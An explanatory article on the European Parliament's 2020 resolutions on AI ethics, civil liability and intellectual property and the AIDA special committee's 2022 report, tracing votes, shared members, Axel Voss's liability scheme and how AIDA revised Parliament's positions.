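# The AIDA Committee and the European Parliament's 2020 resolutions on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property

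## The 2020 resolutions, the special committee and the people they shared

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, adopted three resolutions on artificial intelligence, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. That summer it had also set up the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which worked from September 2020 to March 2022 and wrote a far broader report on AI policy that Parliament adopted on 3 May 2022. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was rapporteur for both the liability resolution and the AIDA report. He drafted each text and negotiated it with the shadow rapporteurs, his counterparts from the other political groups.

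None of the four texts is a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, in April 2021. The resolutions came before that proposal and the AIDA report came after it, so comparing them shows which positions Parliament kept once it had a bill to amend.

### A request for a law, or an opinion

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, whereas members of most national parliaments can introduce bills themselves. The European Parliament amends and votes on the Commission's proposals alongside the Council, where the national governments sit. Resolutions let members of the European Parliament state a position before any proposal exists.

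Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal by a majority of all its members, not just those voting, which in 2020 meant 353 of 705. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons. Ursula von der Leyen, Commission president from December 2019, had promised in her political guidelines to go further and answer such requests with a legislative act. A resolution of this type is called a legislative-initiative resolution and has the letters INL in its file number. An ordinary own-initiative resolution, marked INI, states Parliament's view, and the Commission has no comparable duty to reply to it.

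The ethics and liability resolutions were INLs. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) cites Article 225 and Rule 47, Parliament's internal rule for requests for legislation, and annexes the full text of the regulation members wanted. The liability resolution (European Parliament, 2020) also cites Rule 47 and includes a draft regulation. The intellectual property resolution was an INI and had no draft law attached. Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, gives its legal basis as Rule 54, the rule for own-initiative reports. The AIDA report was also an INI, and its opening list of treaty articles, which runs from 4 to 187, does not include Article 225.

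The titles of the three October 2020 resolutions are a safer guide to their type than the term "own-initiative report", since only the two INLs, on ethics and liability, have the phrase "with recommendations to the Commission" in their titles. Accounts of the package often treat all three as one kind of document, partly because of the terminology used in Brussels. The news agency Agence Europe, in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*, called all three "own-initiative reports" and then added that two of them were legislative. That is defensible, since an INL also starts on Parliament's own initiative, and the ethics report cites Rule 54 alongside Rule 47.

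The Commission was free to ignore the annexed drafts, so calling the resolutions "legislative" can overstate their force. The Commission did cite the ethics resolution in a recital of the AI Act proposal, reproduced by Parltrack, which says the regulation protects ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament".

### From June 2020 to May 2022

The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), the standing committee that prepared all three resolutions, was working on them before AIDA existed. Voss's first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (2020), is dated 4 May 2020 and already has a regulation in its annex. Members then tabled amendments in JURI and in the committees that advised it. Parltrack counts 1,489 on ethics, 588 on liability and 312 on intellectual property.

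Meanwhile, the political groups were negotiating over the new special committee. Early in 2020, Petitjean and Hansens reported in *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee* that it would have no legislative power, could at most adopt an own-initiative report, and should not encroach on the standing committees, including Legal Affairs. The talks then stalled over the committee's title. According to Petitjean and Fontana's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) wanted a committee on AI alone, while the liberal Renew Europe group, which was to get the chair, wanted it to cover digital affairs as well. The eventual name, "artificial intelligence in a digital age", looks like a compromise.

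Parliament set up AIDA on 18 June 2020. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave its 33 members twelve months to analyse AI's future impact on the EU economy, investigate the challenges of deploying it and study the strategies of non-EU countries. They were to give the standing committees an evaluation with medium- and long-term objectives and a roadmap. Their starting point was four Commission documents, one of them about safety and liability. The mandate did not allow AIDA to draft or amend laws.

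At its first meeting, in September 2020, AIDA elected the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache as chair. In the European Parliament's press release *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, Tudorache said AIDA planned to "look beyond regulation" towards a strategic plan. JURI adopted its three reports on 1 October, as its liberal members announced that day in Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The full Parliament voted on 20 October, and AIDA had scheduled its first working meeting for the following week. AIDA therefore overlapped with the work on the resolutions for only about five weeks, and it played no part in them.

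The committee spent the first half of 2021 on six working papers, which covered health, the Green Deal, external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. None was about liability, ethics or intellectual property. In March 2021 Parliament gave AIDA six more months, as Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported. Voss's draft of the final text, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021, and he presented it to the committee a week later. After a round of amendments, AIDA voted on the text on 22 March 2022. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), record that its mandate would end the next day. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* summarises the plenary's adoption of the text in May,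 after the committee's mandate had ended.

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2020 | Plenary sets up AIDA | 574 | 41 | 72 | European Parliament |
| 1 October 2020 | JURI, ethics report | 20 | 0 | 4 | European Parliament |
| 20 October 2020 | Plenary, ethics (INL) | 559 | 44 | 88 | Parltrack |
| 20 October 2020 | Plenary, liability (INL) | 626 | 25 | 40 | Parltrack |
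| 20 October 2020 | Plenary, intellectual property (INI) | 612 | 66 | 12 | Parltrack |
| 22 March 2022 | AIDA, final report (INI) | 25 | 2 | 6 | European Parliament |
| 3 May 2022 | Plenary, AIDA report (INI) | 495 | 34 | 102 | European Parliament |

The liability resolution had the most support of the four texts, with about 91 percent of the votes cast, counting abstentions. The AIDA report got 78 percent, slightly less than the ethics resolution at 81 percent. Abstentions account for most of that gap, since 34 members opposed the AIDA report, fewer than opposed the ethics or intellectual property resolution.

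### Who worked on both

The rapporteurs for all three October 2020 resolutions took seats in AIDA: Voss, for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP); Ibán García del Blanco, the Spanish S&D member who wrote the ethics report; and Stéphane Séjourné, the French Renew member who wrote the intellectual property report. They all voted for the AIDA report in committee.

The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) of 10 July list AIDA's 33 founding full members. Only four of the 24 members who voted on the ethics report in JURI on 1 October 2020 are among them: the three rapporteurs and Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member who became an AIDA vice-chair. The same four are the only members who appear in both the ethics vote and AIDA's own roll call of March 2022.

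Counting shadow rapporteurs raises the figure a little. Parltrack lists six for the liability resolution. Two of them, Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Emmanuel Maurel of the Left group, had founding seats in AIDA. Maurel was also one of the six shadows on the intellectual property resolution, and the only one of those six to take a seat. The ethics voters and both sets of shadows together make 29 people, six of whom became founding members of AIDA.

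The link to Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) was closer. IMCO sent JURI a formal opinion on each of the three files, and the three MEPs who drafted them all joined AIDA: Alexandra Geese of the Greens on ethics, Svenja Hahn of Renew on liability and Adam Bielan of the ECR on intellectual property. Geert Bourgeois, the ECR's shadow rapporteur on Hahn's opinion, also joined. That brings the count to ten of AIDA's 33 founding members.

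| Member | Part in the 2020 texts | AIDA vote, 22 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Axel Voss (EPP) | Rapporteur, liability | For |
| Ibán García del Blanco (S&D) | Rapporteur, ethics | For |
| Stéphane Séjourné (Renew) | Rapporteur, intellectual property | For |
| Geoffroy Didier (EPP) | JURI voter, ethics | For |
| Kosma Złotowski (ECR) | Shadow, liability | Abstained |
| Emmanuel Maurel (The Left) | Shadow, liability and intellectual property | Not on the roll call |
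| Alexandra Geese (Greens) | IMCO opinion, ethics | For |
| Svenja Hahn (Renew) | IMCO opinion, liability | For |
| Adam Bielan (ECR) | IMCO opinion, intellectual property | Abstained |
| Geert Bourgeois (ECR) | Shadow on IMCO's liability opinion | Abstained |

Some MEPs who worked on the 2020 resolutions had no founding seat in AIDA, and their absence may matter as much as the names in the table. Evelyne Gebhardt (S&D), Liesje Schreinemacher (Renew) and Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens), who had negotiated the liability text opposite Voss, were among them. When Voss returned to liability in 2021, the people who had bargained with him for the other large pro-European groups were therefore mostly absent, although Hahn knew the file from IMCO. Tiemo Wölken (S&D), Patrick Breyer (Greens) and Andrzej Halicki (EPP), who had worked on intellectual property, did not move to AIDA either. A few JURI members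 joined other new bodies that summer. Javier Zarzalejos, who had voted on the ethics report, joined the special committee on foreign interference, and Luisa Regimenti, a shadow on intellectual property, joined the one on cancer.

These counts cover full members only. Special committees also have substitutes, some of whom had worked on the 2020 files. The EPP Group's list of AIDA substitutes, for example, includes Ivan Štefanec, a shadow rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on intellectual property. It doesn't include any of the other four EPP members who voted on ethics in JURI.

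The rapporteurs, especially Voss, therefore provided most of the continuity, and it shows in the language. Before the liability vote in October 2020, Voss told colleagues that "our economic survival is at stake", according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. A year later, the AIDA draft described the global technology race as "a fight for survival for the EU", a tone that other groups disputed.

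Tudorache, AIDA's chair, appears neither in JURI's ethics roll call nor in the lists of shadow rapporteurs for the other two files, but later became one of Parliament's two lead rapporteurs on the AI Act. The other, Brando Benifei of S&D, was also a founding member of AIDA and is also missing from the JURI lists. Voss wrote JURI's opinion on the Act, and Hahn was a shadow rapporteur for Renew. The EPP Group later claimed, in a brochure praising its own members, that AIDA's roadmap "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI". The claim should be discounted given its source, but these careers at least make some influence plausible.

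### The documents they shared

EU resolutions open with a list of the texts that members "have regard to". In the version of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) that AIDA sent to the plenary, that list fills more than seven pages. It includes all three resolutions of 20 October 2020 and the report on liability for AI that a Commission expert group published on 21 November 2019. It also includes two September 2020 studies by Parliament's research service, one on a civil liability regime and the other on an ethical framework. The liability study also appears in the preamble of the 2020 liability resolution.

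The overlap in sources is larger on ethics. JURI's ethics report and the AIDA report both cite the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, the ethics guidelines its High-Level Expert Group issued in April 2019, the OECD's recommendation on AI, and Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics.

Lists like these are weak evidence of influence, because drafters cite generously. AIDA's preamble also cites a study called "What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?" But the list does show that the committee had the 2020 positions in front of it from the start. The three resolutions, the expert group's report and both September studies were already in Voss's draft of November 2021. Before the final vote, members kept all six and added other items, including a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

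## Civil liability: Voss's 2020 proposal and AIDA's version of it

AIDA's 2022 report takes whole clauses on liability directly from the 2020 resolution. Both texts address the difficulty of proving a claim. To win an ordinary fault-based claim, a victim has to prove damage, fault, and that the fault caused the damage (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). With AI, fault and causation can be very hard to establish. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) warns that the opacity of some systems could make it extremely expensive, or impossible, to find out who controlled the risk or which code or data caused the harm.

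Paragraph 6 of the resolution describes existing liability regimes as "well-functioning" and proposes only "specific and coordinated adjustments". Producers would stay under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes them liable for harm caused by defective products. Voss saw a gap in the liability of whoever runs the system. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, for example, has no contract with the delivery company and little chance of proving what the company did wrong. Voss compared the company to a car owner, who in many countries pays for accidents regardless of fault.

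### The draft regulation of 2020

The regulation annexed to the resolution has 15 articles and applies to "operators", which Article 3 divides into frontend and backend. A frontend operator benefits from the system's operation and has a degree of control over its risk, such as a company using a delivery robot. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, such as a firm that keeps the robot's navigation software running. The regulation covers backend operators only where the Product Liability Directive does not. Voss's first draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), proposed rules only for "deployers" and grouped backend operators with producers, but members widened the scope before the vote.

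Article 4 makes the operator of a high-risk system strictly liable. The operator cannot escape liability by showing that it took every care or that the system acted autonomously. It can plead force majeure, an event outside its control, and Article 10 reduces or removes its liability where the victim was to blame. Frontend operators must insure the system's operation, and backend operators must insure their services.

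To count as high-risk, a system must have significant potential, when operating autonomously, to cause harm that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected", and it must also be listed in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Voss's draft of May 2020 listed five types: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. Parliament adopted the regulation with the annex blank. Wendehorst, the legal scholar who devised the frontend and backend categories for the Commission expert group's 2019 report, gives some likely reasons in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. She writes that the original list had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and that members may have found it too hard to agree on a better one. It also made sense, in her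 view, to wait for the list of high-risk systems in the AI Act.

Because the annex was blank, the strictest part of the scheme would not have applied to any system. Paragraph 21 of the resolution partly addresses this by providing for strict liability when a system that the Commission has not yet assessed has repeatedly caused serious harm. The draft articles contain no such exception.

For a listed system, Article 5 caps compensation at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or "significant immaterial harm", which means harm to someone's personal interests that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Article 7 gives victims of death or injury 30 years from the date of the harm to bring a claim. For property and immaterial harm, the period ends 10 years after the damage or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first. If a system operated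 in 2025 and its fault damaged a building in 2050, the owner would have until 2055. The periods under the 1985 directive are shorter. Claimants have three years from learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and the producer's liability ends ten years after the product went on sale, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *New Product Liability Directive* (2023).

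Article 8 covers every system outside the annex. Liability is based on fault, but the operator is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. It can do so by showing either that someone activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that it chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and is untraceable or has no money, the operator must still pay.

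If there are several operators, Article 11 lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of them. Under Article 12, an operator that has paid in full can recover part of it from the others, in proportion to the control each had over the risk. If the delivery company paid EUR 2 million and a court put the software firm's share of control at 40 percent, the company could recover EUR 800,000 from the firm. It could also pursue the producer if the robot was defective.

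### Four victims and one cap

Suppose one operation of a listed system injures four people, whose losses are EUR 1 million, EUR 1 million, EUR 0.8 million and EUR 0.4 million. No single loss reaches the EUR 2 million cap, but the total is EUR 3.2 million. Under Article 5(2), when the combined compensation for one operation exceeds the maximum, each payment is reduced in proportion. The victims therefore receive 62.5 percent of their losses, or EUR 625,000, EUR 625,000, EUR 500,000 and EUR 250,000, which leaves EUR 1.2 million uncompensated. They could still sue the producer of a defective system, and the draft encourages member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases.

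If the system is not on the list, the victims get nothing from the operator if it rebuts the presumption of fault. If it fails to, national law sets the amount, and in a country without a cap the operator would owe the full EUR 3.2 million. People injured by a supposedly less dangerous system could therefore recover more than people injured by a high-risk one.

Parliament defended the low ceiling in recital 16, one of the numbered explanations before the articles. It argued that the Product Liability Directive needed a much higher ceiling because one defect can affect a whole product line, whereas the new regulation concerned harm to "a single person resulting from a single operation". That reasoning does not fit Article 5(2), which pools the claims of several people.

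The drafting history probably explains the mismatch. In May 2020 Voss had proposed caps of EUR 10 million for death and injury and EUR 2 million for property, each covering all the victims of one operation. Members later lowered the figures and reworded the caps to refer to "an affected person", but kept the pooling rule. The four victims would have recovered everything under Voss's original figures. They would also recover everything if the cap applied to each person separately, as recital 16 implies, but then the pooling rule would make little sense. Article 6 also mistakenly places compensation for non-fatal injuries under the cap for property damage. Parliament had asked the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission's lawyers would presumably have caught such errors.

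### Objections to the scheme

Wendehorst considers the draft much more mature than Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, whose idea of legal personhood for machines was widely criticised. Her main complaint is about immaterial harm. Strict liability depends only on whether the system caused the loss. If the annex included recruitment software, an applicant whom the software rightly rated as unsuitable could claim lost earnings, even without discrimination or any other wrongdoing. She argues that such claims would be potentially endless and hard to insure.

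Voss excluded non-material harm from his first draft, arguing that anti-discrimination and consumer law dealt with it better. Parliament added it but also asked the Commission to study whether it should be included.

Wendehorst also finds Article 8 too hard on consumers. It treats companies and households alike, so the owner of a smart lawnmower would have to prove all four kinds of diligence, apparently even if a missed update could not have caused the accident. Recital 18 softens this by calling for lighter duties for consumers and by presuming care in some cases, such as when the owner chose a certified product. But recitals only help judges interpret a law, and the article itself requires "all the following actions".

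She also did not think the AI Act could supply the missing annex. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act imposed precautions on systems that might threaten safety or fundamental rights, a far larger group than those dangerous enough to justify strict liability. That group could include a small robot vacuum cleaner. She thought that forcing millions of businesses to insure their robot vacuum cleaners would benefit only the insurance industry.

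Her more basic objection is to having a special regime for AI. She argues that it makes little difference to someone run over by a vehicle whether software or a person was steering, so strict liability for heavy machines in public spaces should cover both. In many other cases, she prefers to hold a business liable for its AI as it would be for an employee doing the same job. Her objection seriously challenges Voss's approach, but her alternative would require the EU to harmonise far more of national liability law than he was proposing.

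Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, called compulsory insurance counterproductive, even though insurers stood to gain from it. Parliament had some doubts too, but kept the obligation. In his first draft, Voss had trusted the market to produce suitable policies. The adopted resolution warns that leaving mandatory insurance entirely to the market would probably lead to "disproportionately high premiums", because insurers had so little data on AI accidents. Parliament asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover.

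### How AIDA rewrote the position

In the AIDA draft that the European Parliament published in November 2021, Voss again saw no need for a complete revision of liability law. Where existing rules would leave victims without compensation, he proposed "a limited new liability mechanism" for claims against operators. He justified it partly on economic grounds, arguing that the operator is often "the cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The mechanism was a condensed version of the 2020 scheme, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest.

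Paragraph 110 of the draft departed further from Parliament's 2020 position. Voss argued that companies could settle liability and other legal problems among themselves by contract, and that small firms would benefit from "a B2B exclusion", an exemption for dealings between businesses. Article 2 of Parliament's 2020 draft regulation, by contrast, voids any agreement that limits a victim's rights, including when the victim is a company.

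AIDA dropped both phrases in its final report, A9-0088/2022, which the European Parliament (2022) published before the plenary vote. Paragraph 136 still describes contracts as a quick and cheap solution between businesses, but adds that legislation may be necessary to protect smaller firms from dominant ones. Paragraph 146 replaces the "limited new liability mechanism" with language from the 2020 resolution. The list of AI's difficult characteristics and the call for "specific and coordinated adjustments" come from paragraph 6 of that resolution, and the sentences on presumed fault from paragraph 20. Parliament kept the passage in the May 2022 plenary vote, and the law firm Pinsent Masons later quoted it as Parliament's position.

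| Subject | 2020 resolution | Voss's AIDA draft, 2021 | Final AIDA report, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to existing law | "Specific and coordinated adjustments" | "Limited new liability mechanism" | "Specific and coordinated adjustments" |
| High-risk systems | Strict liability, compulsory insurance | Strict liability, compulsory insurance | Strict liability, compulsory insurance |
| Other systems | Presumed fault | Presumed fault | Presumed fault |
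| Dealings between businesses | Contracts cannot limit victims' rights | Exclusion favoured | Contracts useful, but smaller firms may need legal protection |
| Caps and time limits | Set out in draft articles | None | None |
| List of high-risk systems | Annex planned but left blank | None | None |

The amendments changed the wording more than the substance for victims. Voss had already kept the three main elements of the 2020 scheme, and the amendments mostly removed his suggestions that any new law should be small. Not every edit favoured victims. Voss wrote that changes to the legal definitions of "product" and "producer" seemed necessary, for instance to include software and backend operators, but the final version says only that they "may be considered".

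The final report is also vaguer than the 2020 text. It doesn't say who would be strictly liable for a high-risk system, and it has no caps, annex or procedure for classifying systems. AIDA had less reason to supply these details because the Commission was already preparing a proposal, which paragraph 143 anticipates.

Paragraph 143 also describes the Product Liability Directive and national fault-based rules as able, in principle, to "remain the centrepiece legislation" for most harm caused by AI. This seems to conflict with paragraph 22, on health, where AIDA found that existing frameworks "do not uphold the right of patients to legal redress" after misdiagnosis or incorrect treatment through AI. The two paragraphs are consistent if medicine is an exception to the general rule. But under the 2020 scheme, these patients would more likely have had to rely on presumed fault than on strict liability.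 Recital 13 of the draft regulation contrasts high-risk uses with surgery in a hospital, where the people exposed are known in advance and have usually consented.

### What became law

Parliament's 2020 resolution says that common rules for AI "should only take the form of a regulation", and paragraph 121 of the AIDA report extends this demand to all new digital laws in areas such as AI. Voss's reason was that a single digital market needed identical rules. On 28 September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022), which each member state would have had to write into its own law.

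The European Commission wrote in *Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* that its proposal delivered on Parliament's request. The proposal shared Parliament's aim of making claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which was a stronger version of the producers' duty to provide information in Article 8 of the 2020 draft. But the Commission left out strict liability and compulsory insurance. It had considered both and preferred to ease the burden of proof first and review the need for strict liability later.

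The Commission's proposal gave victims less help than Parliament's even on the burden of proof. Parliament wanted courts to presume that the operator was at fault. Under the Commission's version, the victim would generally have had to prove fault, and a court could then presume that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have had to show, for example, that the company had ignored the instructions for use. The *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, asked for something close to the 2020 scheme, with strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems and a reversed burden of proof for the others.

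Voss also became rapporteur for the directive, but Parliament never adopted a position on it. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, citing "No foreseeable agreement". Voss, who had begun consulting industry on the rules that month, told Euronews (2025) that the result would be "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". In the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, he blamed pressure from industry lobbyists. He also rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, saying that the Act is meant to prevent harm, whereas liability rules apply once harm has occurred.

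Lobbying probably does not fully explain the withdrawal. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the directive's prospects were already poor. Voss also lacked the full support of his own group, the EPP. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the group, welcomed the withdrawal and considered the directive flawed and unnecessary, according to ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive*.

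The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day in 2022, passed more easily. The EU adopted it in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable without fault for defects that cause death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files, and they can also be liable for defects caused by later updates. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Parliament had asked for much of this in paragraph 8 of the 2020 resolution, and paragraph 145 of the AIDA report returned to the definitions of product and producer.

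In 2020 Parliament called product liability and the new operator regime "two pillars of a common liability framework", but only the product pillar now exists. If a defective robot injured the four people in the example, they could sue its manufacturer under the revised directive, which has no cap. If the robot had no defect and the delivery company had used it badly, they would depend on national law. Nannini argues that such a division into 27 national regimes hurts European start-ups more than large foreign companies, which can afford the legal advice.

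Voss continued to seek EU rules for the remaining cases. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) reported that he and Brando Benifei of the S&D protested against the withdrawal in a joint letter in April 2025. Later that year, one of his advisers argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* for reviving the directive or replacing it with an "AI Liability Regulation", the legal form Voss had asked for in 2020.

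## Ethical rules: what AIDA kept and what it changed

AIDA kept Parliament's 2020 demand for binding rules on high-risk AI, but it left more of the checking to companies. The 2020 ethics resolution had asked for a regulation because voluntary guidance, such as the High-Level Expert Group's, seemed a good starting point but could not ensure that developers act fairly (Recital Z). García del Blanco, the rapporteur, therefore wanted public authorities to assess risky systems and certify those that met the rules.

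### The regulation requested in 2020

The European Parliament annexed a draft regulation of 24 articles to the resolution. Article 5 applies to all AI, robotics and related technologies in the EU. It requires respect for EU law, human dignity, autonomy and safety, which adds little to existing obligations. Most of the new duties are in Chapter II, which Article 6 limits to high-risk technologies.

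| Article | Rule for high-risk technologies |
|---|---|
| 7 | Full human oversight at any time, including the ability to alter or halt the system |
| 8 | Security, a fall-back plan, reliability, accuracy, explainability, and telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| 9 | No bias or discrimination, unless different treatment has a legitimate aim and is proportionate and necessary |
| 10 | No interference in elections or spreading of disinformation; respect for workers' rights, equal opportunities and intellectual property |
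| 11 | An environmental assessment by a public authority, with measures to limit the damage |
| 12 | Remote biometric identification in public areas only by public authorities, for substantial public interest purposes |
| 13 | A right to seek redress for harm caused by a breach |

Some of these duties would have been hard to meet. Article 8 requires all of a system's operations to be reproducible, which is difficult if the system keeps learning from new data. Article 9 requires software, algorithms and data to be unbiased, a standard that Voss later argued no data set could reach.

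Under Article 14 of the ethics resolution, a technology is high-risk if it carries a significant risk of harm in breach of fundamental rights or safety rules. Article 4 defines harm broadly enough to include losing a job, an educational opportunity or one's privacy. The liability resolution used "high-risk" more narrowly, and Voss's original list for it did not include educational software. A program that grades students could therefore be high-risk under the ethics resolution but not under the liability resolution.

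The ethics resolution also came with a completed annex, unlike the liability resolution. The annex lists eight high-risk sectors: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, defence and security, finance, and parts of the public sector such as border control and the courts. It also lists 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment, automated driving, political campaigns and autonomous military systems. Parliament called the annex "exhaustive and cumulative", meaning that a system counted as high-risk only if it was in a listed sector and had a listed use.

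Software that ranks job applicants would meet both conditions. The national supervisory authority would then decide whether it posed a significant risk. If so, the authority would check the software against Articles 6 to 12 and, if it passed, issue a European certificate of ethical compliance under Article 16. Developers of less risky systems could apply for the certificate voluntarily. Paragraph 136 suggests making the certificate a condition for public contracts involving high-risk AI. But no article expressly forbids the sale of an uncertified system, and the draft contains no fines.

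The cumulative test also left gaps. Political campaigning is a listed use, but a party's voter-targeting software doesn't clearly belong to any listed sector. Remote biometric identification is not a listed use. On a strict reading, a supermarket's facial recognition cameras would therefore not be a high-risk system, and Article 12, which reserves such identification for public authorities, would not apply to the supermarket. The Commission could have closed these gaps later by updating the annex under Article 14.

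Article 18 requires every member state to designate an independent supervisory authority, which would also be the first point of contact for suspected breaches. Under Article 20, the Commission or other EU bodies would coordinate these authorities. The committee amendments republished by Parltrack show that García del Blanco originally proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence. Members removed it from the articles, but his explanatory statement still refers to the agency. The committee's version also cites an "Article 7bis" that doesn't exist. The adopted text, published by the European Parliament (2020), corrects this to Article 15 but leaves some other cross-references wrong.

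Voss also proposed amendments to this text, collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, in which he tried to focus the framework on high-risk technologies and give businesses more leeway. Recital L of the resolution opens with wording he had proposed, "in addition to adjustments to existing legislation". He had much more control over the starting text a year later, with the AIDA draft.

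### From authority checks to self-assessment

Paragraph 3 of the 2020 resolution puts the precautionary principle "at the heart of any regulatory framework" for AI. This principle lets authorities act against a possible serious harm before they have conclusive evidence of it. Voss's European Parliament draft of November 2021 did not mention it. The final report, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), restored the principle in paragraph 19, but only for cases where precaution is justified. The change from 2020 is partly one of emphasis, because paragraph 4 of the 2020 resolution already required any legislation to be necessary and proportionate.

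AIDA made a clearer change to the method of classifying risk. Paragraphs 133 and 134 of its report base the classification on a system's concrete use and context instead of requiring a match on two closed lists. Voss's draft gave drones as an example, since the same technology can serve as a toy or a weapon. This approach could cover the voter-targeting software that the 2020 annex seems to miss. But companies would find it harder to predict whether their products were high-risk, unless lawmakers turned the criteria into a list, as the Commission had done in its proposal for the AI Act.

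Voss wanted firm limits on what the law would cover. Paragraph 108 of his draft distinguished a minority of high-risk uses from a "vast majority" of low-risk ones, for which businesses should regulate themselves. He also wrote that the EU should not regulate AI "as a technology". The final report is less categorical. *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI* (Pingen, 2022) reports that members concluded the EU should not "always" regulate AI as a technology. They also replaced the call for self-regulation with the view that many low-risk uses may need transparency rules for consumers and other users.

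Paragraph 111 of the draft would have prevented any new ethical guidelines from being stricter than the rules already in force for human or automated actions. AIDA did not keep this limit in that form. One argument for stricter rules is that software can repeat the same mistake across thousands of loan applications, and the people affected may have no way of noticing. The limit still has some appeal, since it seems odd to hold a bank's software to a higher standard than the loan officer it replaces.

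It also dropped Voss's plan to divide ethical principles into three tiers. The first tier contained mandatory principles such as avoiding harm, respecting human dignity and protecting democracy. The second contained good practices such as transparency and explainability, and the third covered environmental and social sustainability. Public authorities might have required the sustainability principles in their contracts, but most companies would only have been "encouraged" to follow anything beyond the first tier. The 2020 draft regulation, by contrast, would have made both explainability and an environmental assessment legal duties for every high-risk system. Paragraph 137 of the final report keeps mandatory principles alongside good practices, without the three tiers.

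AIDA's final position on assessment fell between Voss's draft and the 2020 resolution. Voss considered mandatory self-assessment sufficient if authorities monitored the market and enforced the rules afterwards. He compared it to CE marking, the system in which manufacturers declare that their products meet EU requirements, and warned that heavier procedures could make some AI businesses unviable. The developer of the recruitment software would have needed a national authority's approval under the 2020 text, but could have done the assessment itself under Voss's draft. Paragraph 141 of the final report combines self-assessment with third-party checks, but does not specify which systems would need both.

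| Subject | 2020 resolution | Voss's AIDA draft, 2021 | Final AIDA report, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | At the heart of the framework | Not mentioned | When justified |
| High-risk systems | Listed sector and listed use | Concrete use and context, among other criteria | Concrete use and context |
| Low-risk systems | Existing law, voluntary certificate | Self-regulation | Transparency rules in many cases |
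| Ethical principles | Legal duties for high-risk systems | Three tiers, mostly voluntary for companies | Mandatory principles and good practices |
| Assessment | By national authorities | By the company | By the company, complemented by third parties |

The definition of AI caused less trouble. The 2020 draft defines AI, somewhat circularly, as a system that "displays intelligent behaviour". Voss preferred to align EU law with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, because shared terms would help the EU shape international rules. AIDA kept this position in paragraph 132.

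### The dispute over global competition

Progressive groups objected to the draft's focus on global competition. If AI law is meant to protect people, competitors' speed is a poor reason to weaken it. Voss began with a "global tech race" and compared the EU with the US and China at length before making any recommendations. The 2020 resolution instead begins with the protection of rights and treats business success as a result of public trust. At the time, García del Blanco, of the S&D, argued against self-regulation because public institutions must pursue aims "beyond mere economic profitability".

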